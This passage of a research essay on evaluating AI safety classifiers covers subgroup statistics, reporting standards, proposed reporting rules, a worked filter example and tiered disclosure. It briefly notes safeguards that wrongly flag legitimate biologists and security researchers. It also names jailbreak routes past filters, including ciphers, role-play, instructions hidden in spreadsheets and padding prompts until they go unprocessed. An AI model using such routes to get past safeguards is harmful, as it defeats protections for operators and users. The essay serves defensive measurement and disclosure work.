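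Hierarchical models should help more when there is little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on a test of AI agents and finds hierarchical models the most stable. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters. But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate for an unusual subgroup. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test scores, includes subgroups that average about two students per state. For these, heavy pooling made the intervals more likely to contain the true mean, but it increased the error of the estimates when a subgroup differed from the data it was pooled with.

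*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which the drug fails in a single subgroup, much like a classifier with one blind spot. Shrinkage gave better estimates than separate analysis for whichever subgroup looked worst. But one type of model identified the right subgroup in only 62% of simulations with a bell-curve prior, and in 65% with a prior that allows for a few large exceptions.

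Testers can fit several models before choosing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted both separate and partially pooled models to five laboratory tasks, then chose between versions by how well they predicted left-out data. This check may favour a model that predicts most subgroups well but one small subgroup badly, so the raw counts are still worth reading.

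### Crossed subgroups

A weakness may appear only where two kinds of subgroup overlap. When Abdelnasser and colleagues tested the multilingual chatbot Qwen 3.8 27B, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of its replies in Modern Standard Arabic and 2.5% to 3.6% in the regional varieties. For requests about intellectual property, the rate was 3.0% in Modern Standard Arabic and 17.5% to 33.1% in the regional varieties, while for privacy it stayed below 1%. A table by language alone would show a small problem everywhere, and one by harm alone would hide the differences between varieties of Arabic.

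Splitting a test set by several attributes at once quickly leaves few items in each subgroup. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Safety benchmarks have the same problem. If the prompts in *TRACE* were spread evenly over its 180 combinations of harm, attack strategy and language, each combination would have about six harmful prompts.

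According to Herlihy and colleagues, evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into a category like "other", which hides them again. They instead use a regression that estimates an overall level, an adjustment for each attribute and a further adjustment for each combination, while penalising large adjustments. Suppose recall is 95% on plain English requests, 80% on ciphered English ones and 90% on plain Zulu ones. If the cipher lowers recall by 15 points in both languages, recall on ciphered Zulu requests should be 75%. The regression would start near that figure and move away only if the data were strong enough. In their tests, this method was more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. But if the classifier actually catches only 10% of ciphered Zulu requests, a handful of prompts may leave the estimate too high.

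A minimum size is simpler, but some combinations will have too few items to meet it. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required 100 items per combination, which left most of the table empty, and filled the empty cells with synthetic data. Safety testers can also write new prompts for an empty combination. A hundred rewrites of five seed prompts would still be a small sample, though, so the most dangerous combinations should get new seed prompts first.

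### Choosing subgroups and confirming weak ones

Subgroups can come from a threat model (a list of who might attack and how) or from a published list of harms. Choosing them before the test limits selective reporting, as long as the tester publishes the results for all of them. Cohen and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic studies from 2010 in which 88% stated no clear hypothesis, which makes it hard to tell planned results from lucky ones. A fixed list can also help testers find gaps in their data. Abdelnasser and colleagues started from the MLCommons list of harms, found too few requests about defamation and added 100. They also left out specialised advice, because automated classifiers could not judge disclaimers consistently. A developer who writes its own list can still omit the attacks its classifier handles badly, even if it fixes the list in advance.

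Grouping by source dataset takes no extra labelling and leaves evaluators less room to choose the subgroups. But a dataset may mix several kinds of attack, and a low score can reflect the dataset's style or labels instead of the attack. Two datasets with the same kind of attack can also give very different results, as HarmBench and AdvBench did for Fomin's probes.

Neither method finds a weakness that nobody thought of, but an automatic search can, by grouping similar prompts or by looking for combinations of features, such as length, topic and language, that predict a miss. It also tests far more subgroups than a person would. Among 1,000 candidate subgroups of 20 prompts, about 43 would show a recall of 75% or less by chance, even if the true recall were 90% in all of them. The lowest recall found in such a search is therefore almost certain to be below that subgroup's true recall.

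Testing flagged subgroups on new prompts can separate real weaknesses from chance results. Suppose one subgroup in 20 has a true recall of 60% and the rest have 90%. If the tester flags every subgroup where the classifier catches 15 or fewer of 20 prompts, just over half of the flags will be real. The tester then runs 100 new prompts from each flagged subgroup and keeps the flag if the classifier catches 80 or fewer. More than 99% of the remaining flags will be real, and the second test will remove almost none of the real weaknesses found in the first.

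The tester has to define the subgroup before collecting the new prompts. The definition can be a description, such as "requests written in a cipher", or a cluster that no one can describe, provided the software can assign new prompts to it. The new prompts also need new seeds, because if they are rewrites of prompts the classifier missed, it will probably miss them for the same reason. Splitting the original test set in two, as Movahhedrad and colleagues did, takes less work but leaves fewer prompts for each step. Once a developer retrains the classifier on the confirmed failures, those prompts can no longer show whether the weakness is gone, so the next test needs a new set.

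## Reporting rules for safety classifier evaluations

A tester can measure a classifier's recall on each type of attack and still publish only the pooled score. AI developers currently choose how much detail to release, and STREAM, a 28-point standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, does not require results by subgroup.

### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives three numbers for how well each model does its main job, labelling content under an operator's policy: accuracy on OpenAI's own test and F1 on each of two public datasets. Its tables by harm category and by language measure how the models behave as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of general-knowledge questions correctly in Spanish and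 60% in Yoruba, but OpenAI notes that these results do not directly measure classification. An operator filtering posts in Yoruba therefore can't learn from them how many harmful posts the model would miss.

The accuracy figure pools policies as well as prompts. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%. A model that is right with probability a under each of k policies, with independent errors, gets all k right with probability a^k. With five policies, a score of 46.3% could mean about 86% accuracy under every policy, or perfect labels under four and 46.3% accuracy under the fifth. OpenAI reports neither the number of policies nor the results for each.

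When Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines correct flags with false alarms and averages over all users. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and security researchers, the safeguards could trigger in all of those sessions and in 1% of the others, and the average would still be 4.96%. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a partial remedy for the newer version. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

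A company can also publish recall on a single attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls. A pooled score leaves out this kind of detail, but this figure covers an attack that Anthropic already knew about and doesn't indicate recall on other attacks.

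Some disclosures contain no rates. For example, OpenAI states in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the chatbot handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Both rates can improve overall while one gets worse for some users. Security researchers may be among those users, since OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

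### What existing guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what developers should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reviewers give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

Several of the criteria would suit safety classifiers. Developers have to give the number of test items and, if they used only part of a test, explain how they chose that part. They also have to include a measure of uncertainty, say whether they checked an automated grader against people or another grader, and say whether they decided before or after the test what would count as a worrying score.

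None of the criteria covers results by subgroup. In one invented example of good reporting, a model averages 47.3% on a test but reaches 68.8% in its best run, and the extra correct answers fall mostly in the two most worrying subject categories. A developer could leave out the category breakdown and still get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum score as well as the mean in most cases, because one dangerous answer can matter more than typical performance. Reporting a classifier's recall on its weakest subgroup would serve a similar purpose.

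STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test. Outsiders can check compliance without the developer's help, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does for several recent model reports.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* applies more directly to safety classifiers, because it covers measures that prevent misuse. It sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include expert attempts to break the safeguards and tests on existing datasets. None of the steps specifies how to divide up the results, but the first would help developers choose subgroups.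 For example, a developer who promises to prevent malicious cyberattacks needs to report recall on requests for them.

Government bodies have also published more general advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft in January 2026, with one of its three sections on analysing and reporting results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) takes evaluators through an automated evaluation step by step. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. With that documentation, readers would know that a score is pooled, but they would still need the counts to work out recall on any subgroup. In medicine, the US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*,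 a draft guidance for device makers, includes an example of a completed model card, a short summary of what a system does and how well it performs.

For graders of jailbreak success, Bin Safi proposed a minimum of eight items in November 2026:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Grader | Exact version and size, number of verdicts per reply, and how votes are combined |
| 2. Label counts | How often each grader used each label |
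| 3. Instructions | The exact text, and how much any revision changed the results |
| 4. Empty replies | How the grader should label replies that are not refusals but contain nothing harmful |
| 5. Randomness | The sampling settings, and how often the grader contradicts itself |
| 6. Requests | Where the harmful requests came from and how the tester filtered them |
| 7. Human labels | Sample size, selection, guidelines and blinding, or a statement that nobody checked |
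| 8. Two rates | The share of replies that comply and the share that do not refuse |

These items take almost no effort to report. Bin Safi reported seven of them and left out part of the first only because Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of two of the graders.

The study's results support several of the items. On the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B, the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader. Encoded requests often produced garbled replies. The reference grader found no compliance in 100 replies to encoded requests, but the eight graders counted between 49 and 100 of them as non-refusals. Non-refusal rates also differed by dataset, at 58% for requests from one and 43% for requests from another.

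The list requires label counts for each grader but not for each attack. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 110 of the Qwen replies as compliance, compared with 152 for the reference grader. Its total looks plausible even though it confirmed only two of the 26 successes with stories. Randomness is also a bigger problem in small subgroups. When the reference grader judged each Qwen reply three times, its verdicts differed on 12.1% of them, but the success rate over all 900 replies stayed between 16.6% and 17.0% because most of the changes cancelled out. Such changes are less likely to cancel out in the 100 replies to a single attack.

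### Nine proposed rules

The nine rules below are a proposal. They go further than the medical checklists, including the one that Sounderajah and colleagues wrote for AI, by making results for each subgroup compulsory. The first seven form a minimum that a tester can meet without new prompts or labels:

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the subgroups before the test and mark any added later | Choosing subgroups because the results look good | Planning time, and the list may omit a new kind of attack |
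| 2. Fix one threshold before the test and give recall and the false-positive rate there | Picking the best threshold for each dataset, or buying recall with false alarms | Less useful to operators who need another threshold |
| 3. Give the numbers of harmful and harmless items in each subgroup, and how many of each the classifier flagged | Losing a small failing subgroup in the average | A longer table, which attackers can also read |
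| 4. Give an interval for every rate | Mistaking luck for a strength or weakness | One formula, or resampling if items are variants of each other |
| 5. Count items that the classifier could not process | Dropping difficult cases from the total | The tester must know what the operator's system does with them |
| 6. State the weights behind any overall score | Letting dataset sizes decide the ranking | Someone has to defend the weights |
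| 7. Put the lowest recall and highest false-positive rate of any adequately sampled subgroup beside the averages | Letting good results make up for a failure | Readers may fixate on a subgroup that matters little |

The other two rules belong to a fuller version, because they require new data:

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Test on datasets from sources that the developer did not use in training | Rewarding a classifier for recognising familiar datasets | New prompts, and outsiders often can't check what was in the training data |
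| 9. Measure the error of the reference labels or grader in each subgroup | Mistaking labelling errors for differences between attacks | Human labelling, by experts for some topics |

If a tester follows only one rule, it should be rule 3, because readers can calculate the other figures from the counts it requires. Readers cannot tell from the counts when the tester chose the threshold and subgroups, or how many items the tester dropped, so rules 1, 2 and 5 require testers to state these facts.

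The tester also has to decide in advance what "adequately sampled" means. One reasonable cut-off is 100 harmful prompts from different seed requests, which gives a margin of error of about six points at a recall of 90%. Smaller subgroups stay in the table, but one should count as the weakest only if its whole confidence interval lies below the recall of every larger subgroup.

If a filter protects one chatbot, the fuller version should also report recall on the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer. The tester would need to run every harmful request through the chatbot and repeat this after each major update.

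### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its new prompt filter catches 92% of harmful prompts and flags 1.4% of harmless ones. Under the minimum rules, the developer would also publish this table:

| Subgroup | Harmful prompts caught | Recall (95% interval) | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in English | 1,470 of 1,500 | 98% (97% to 99%) | 30 of 6,000 | 0.5% (0.4% to 0.7%) |
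| Stories and role-play | 170 of 200 | 85% (79% to 89%) | 14 of 200 | 7% (4% to 11%) |
| Ciphers | 36 of 120 | 30% (23% to 39%) | 4 of 100 | 4% (2% to 10%) |
| Plain requests in Zulu | 92 of 100 | 92% (85% to 96%) | 38 of 100 | 38% (29% to 48%) |
| Very long prompts | 54 of 100 | 54% (44% to 63%) | 3 of 100 | 3% (1% to 8%) |
| Instructions hidden in spreadsheets | 2 of 10 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0 of 10 | 0% (0% to 28%) |
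| All prompts | 1,824 of 2,030 | 90% (88% to 91%) | 89 of 6,510 | 1.4% (1.1% to 1.7%) |

The remaining entries are short:

| Topic | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | Five named before the test; spreadsheets added later |
| Threshold | 0.7, fixed before the test |
| Items not processed | 80 very long prompts, half of them harmful; the system let them all through |
| Weights | Every prompt counts equally, so plain English supplies 74% of the harmful prompts and 92% of the harmless ones |
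| Lowest recall (at least 100 harmful prompts) | Ciphers, 30% |
| Highest false-positive rate (at least 100 harmless prompts) | Zulu, 38% |

Overall recall is 90%. The developer advertised 92% because it left out the 40 harmful prompts that the filter did not process. The subgroup results matter much more than this difference. An operator who reads the table would trust the filter only with plain requests in English, although the announcement suggests that it is ready for general use. The filter misses 70% of the ciphered requests and lets through anything too long for it to process, so an attacker could add filler to any request until it passes. It would also block more than a third of harmless prompts in Zulu. Ciphered and very long requests are 11% of the harmful prompts but account for 63% of the misses.

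The table also helps the operator choose a remedy. Recall in Zulu is high, so raising the threshold for flagging prompts in that language might remove many of the false alarms without missing too many attacks. Blocking every prompt that the filter can't process would raise recall on very long prompts from 54% to 94%, but also their false-positive rate from 3% to 43%. A company whose users often paste in whole documents could not accept that and would need a filter that can process them. For the spreadsheets, the operator can only ask for more tests, because recall could be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

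Following the two extra rules could change some of these conclusions. Suppose experts recheck the ciphered prompts and find that 18 of the 120 labelled harmful are gibberish. Even if the filter correctly let all 18 through, its recall on the rest would be only 36 out of 102, or 35%, so labelling errors would not explain the failure. If the developer also tests the filter on 100 harmful stories from a source absent from the training data and it catches 61, the 85% recall on stories would overstate how well it catches unfamiliar ones.

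### The cost of more detail

Splitting existing results into subgroups takes an afternoon if the items already have the right tags, but collecting and labelling missing prompts takes much longer. A developer who wants 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of 12 subgroups needs 4,800 prompts. If three people each spend a minute labelling every prompt, the labelling takes 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person. Writing the prompts takes extra time, and an expert would need more than a minute to check a biological protocol.

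Most teams could not test every combination of subgroups. Ten kinds of attack, 12 harms and five languages make 600 combinations, and testing each with 100 harmful prompts would take 60,000 prompts. The rules therefore cover only the subgroups that the tester has named. A sensible list would include each kind of attack, harm and language separately, plus the few combinations most dangerous to miss.

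McCaslin and colleagues faced the same objection when they designed STREAM, and they wanted developers to be able to report what they already do without much extra work. They wrote model answers for their criteria, many of which took only a few sentences. The minimum rules follow the same approach, so a small academic team could meet them by publishing a longer table. The fuller version makes more sense for companies whose classifiers protect widely used chatbots, because a missed weakness there can do far more harm and these companies can afford the labelling.

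### Gaming the subgroups

A developer who chooses the subgroups can hide a weakness by merging them. In the worked example, the developer could combine the plain and ciphered requests into one group called "English requests". The filter catches 1,506 of those 1,620 prompts, so recall would be 93%, and the failure on ciphers would disappear from the table.

Splitting a subgroup can also hide a weakness. If the developer divided the 120 ciphered requests into three kinds of cipher with 40 each, none would reach the cut-off of 100. If the filter caught 12 of each 40, the interval would be 18% to 45%. That is entirely below the 54% recall on very long prompts, so the exception for small subgroups would still expose the weakness. But with 12 kinds of cipher and ten requests each, catching three of ten would give an interval of 11% to 60%, which includes 54%, so no single cipher would count as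 the weakest subgroup. The developer would report the spreadsheets instead, and readers could attribute each cipher's low recall to chance.

Combining all the undersized subgroups into one row would prevent this. In the example, that row would contain the 120 ciphered requests and the 10 spreadsheets, and its recall would be 29%.

A shared list of subgroups would leave developers less room to choose their own. It could combine the MLCommons list of harms with the main published types of jailbreak. But developers might then train their classifiers to do well on that list and neglect everything else. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. An outside tester could counter this by adding a few subgroups after the developer has finished the classifier, and by writing new prompts for each round of testing.

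Developers could also publish the result for each prompt without the prompt. Each row would list the prompt's attack form, language, type of harm, length, reference label and classifier score. Other researchers could then regroup the results, try different thresholds and look for weaknesses the developer had not considered. They would have to trust the developer's tags, because they could not read the prompts.

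### Losing a simple ranking

Buyers often want to know which classifier is best, and a table of subgroup results may not give them a clear answer. The rules allow an overall score, but only alongside the subgroup results, which may rank the classifiers differently. If one classifier does at least as well as another in every subgroup, on both recall and false alarms, the ranking is still clear. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the choice of weights, which a single score hides.

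Operators can simplify the comparison by setting requirements first, as the AI Security Institute recommends for safeguards in general. For example, an operator might require at least 80% recall on every attack form and a false-positive rate of at most 5% in every language. The operator would reject any classifier that misses either requirement and rank the others by price or by their expected errors on its own traffic. The filter in the worked example would fail the recall requirement on ciphers and the false-positive requirement on Zulu, even though its overall figures meet both.

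The operator should also decide beforehand how to treat uncertainty. The filter's 85% recall on stories meets the 80% requirement, but the lower end of its interval is 79%. Requiring the lower end to pass gives developers a reason to test more prompts, because a subgroup with too few prompts would fail even if its recall were high. It also means rejecting some good classifiers whose developers could not afford large tests.

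A public leaderboard could let readers enter their own requirements and weights. Companies would probably still advertise whichever ranking they topped, but readers could see which requirements and weights produced it.

### Showing attackers where to aim

An attacker who read the table in the worked example would know to use a cipher or a very long prompt. The table helps more if these weaknesses are hard to find without it. Anyone can download an open classifier and try thousands of prompts in private, so a published table adds little to what an attacker could learn alone. The operator of a closed service, however, sees every attempt and can ban the account. Suppose an attacker gets only one attempt and chooses at random between a plain request, a story and a cipher. The filter misses these 2%, 15% and 70% of the time, so the attempt has a 29% chance of success. With the table, the attacker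 would choose the cipher and have a 70% chance.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. An operator who doesn't know about the weakness won't add a second filter for ciphers, and a developer has less reason to fix a failure that nobody else knows about.

Tiered disclosure is a compromise. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an industry group of AI developers, proposes three tiers for safety evaluations involving biology. The public would get the methods, main findings and limitations, trusted networks would get detailed analyses, and specific weaknesses of a model would stay private. Some items can move to another tier depending on the results. Safety classifier evaluations could use a similar division:

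| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The number of subgroups, threshold, weights, overall recall, lowest recall without the subgroup's name, and all false-positive rates |
| Operators, government AI institutes and approved researchers | The full table |
| The developer and an outside auditor | The prompts that got through |

The false-positive rates can stay public because they matter most to ordinary users and give attackers little help. Even if operators never see the prompts, they need the full table to decide which other protections to add.

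Removing a row from a public table would not keep its counts secret. If the developer published every count except those for ciphers, a reader could subtract the other rows from the total and recover the 36 catches out of 120. The developer would have to leave out the totals too, or replace the subgroup names with letters. Letters would not hide a subgroup that comes from a public dataset with a recognisable number of prompts. Publishing only the summary figures, as in the first tier, avoids the problem.

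The public would also need some assurance that the withheld results exist and that the summary is accurate. STREAM has a rule that could help, which lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the published report. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests sharing the full case for the safeguards with outside reviewers and possibly publishing a redacted version.

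A developer could still use security as an excuse to hide bad results indefinitely. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often report them privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Developers of safety classifiers could similarly release a withheld row once they have fixed the weakness or the deadline has passed. A deadline works less well if nobody knows how to fix the problem, because publication would help attackers more than defenders. Those results could stay with operators and auditors longer if an outsider periodically checks that the developer is still working on a fix.
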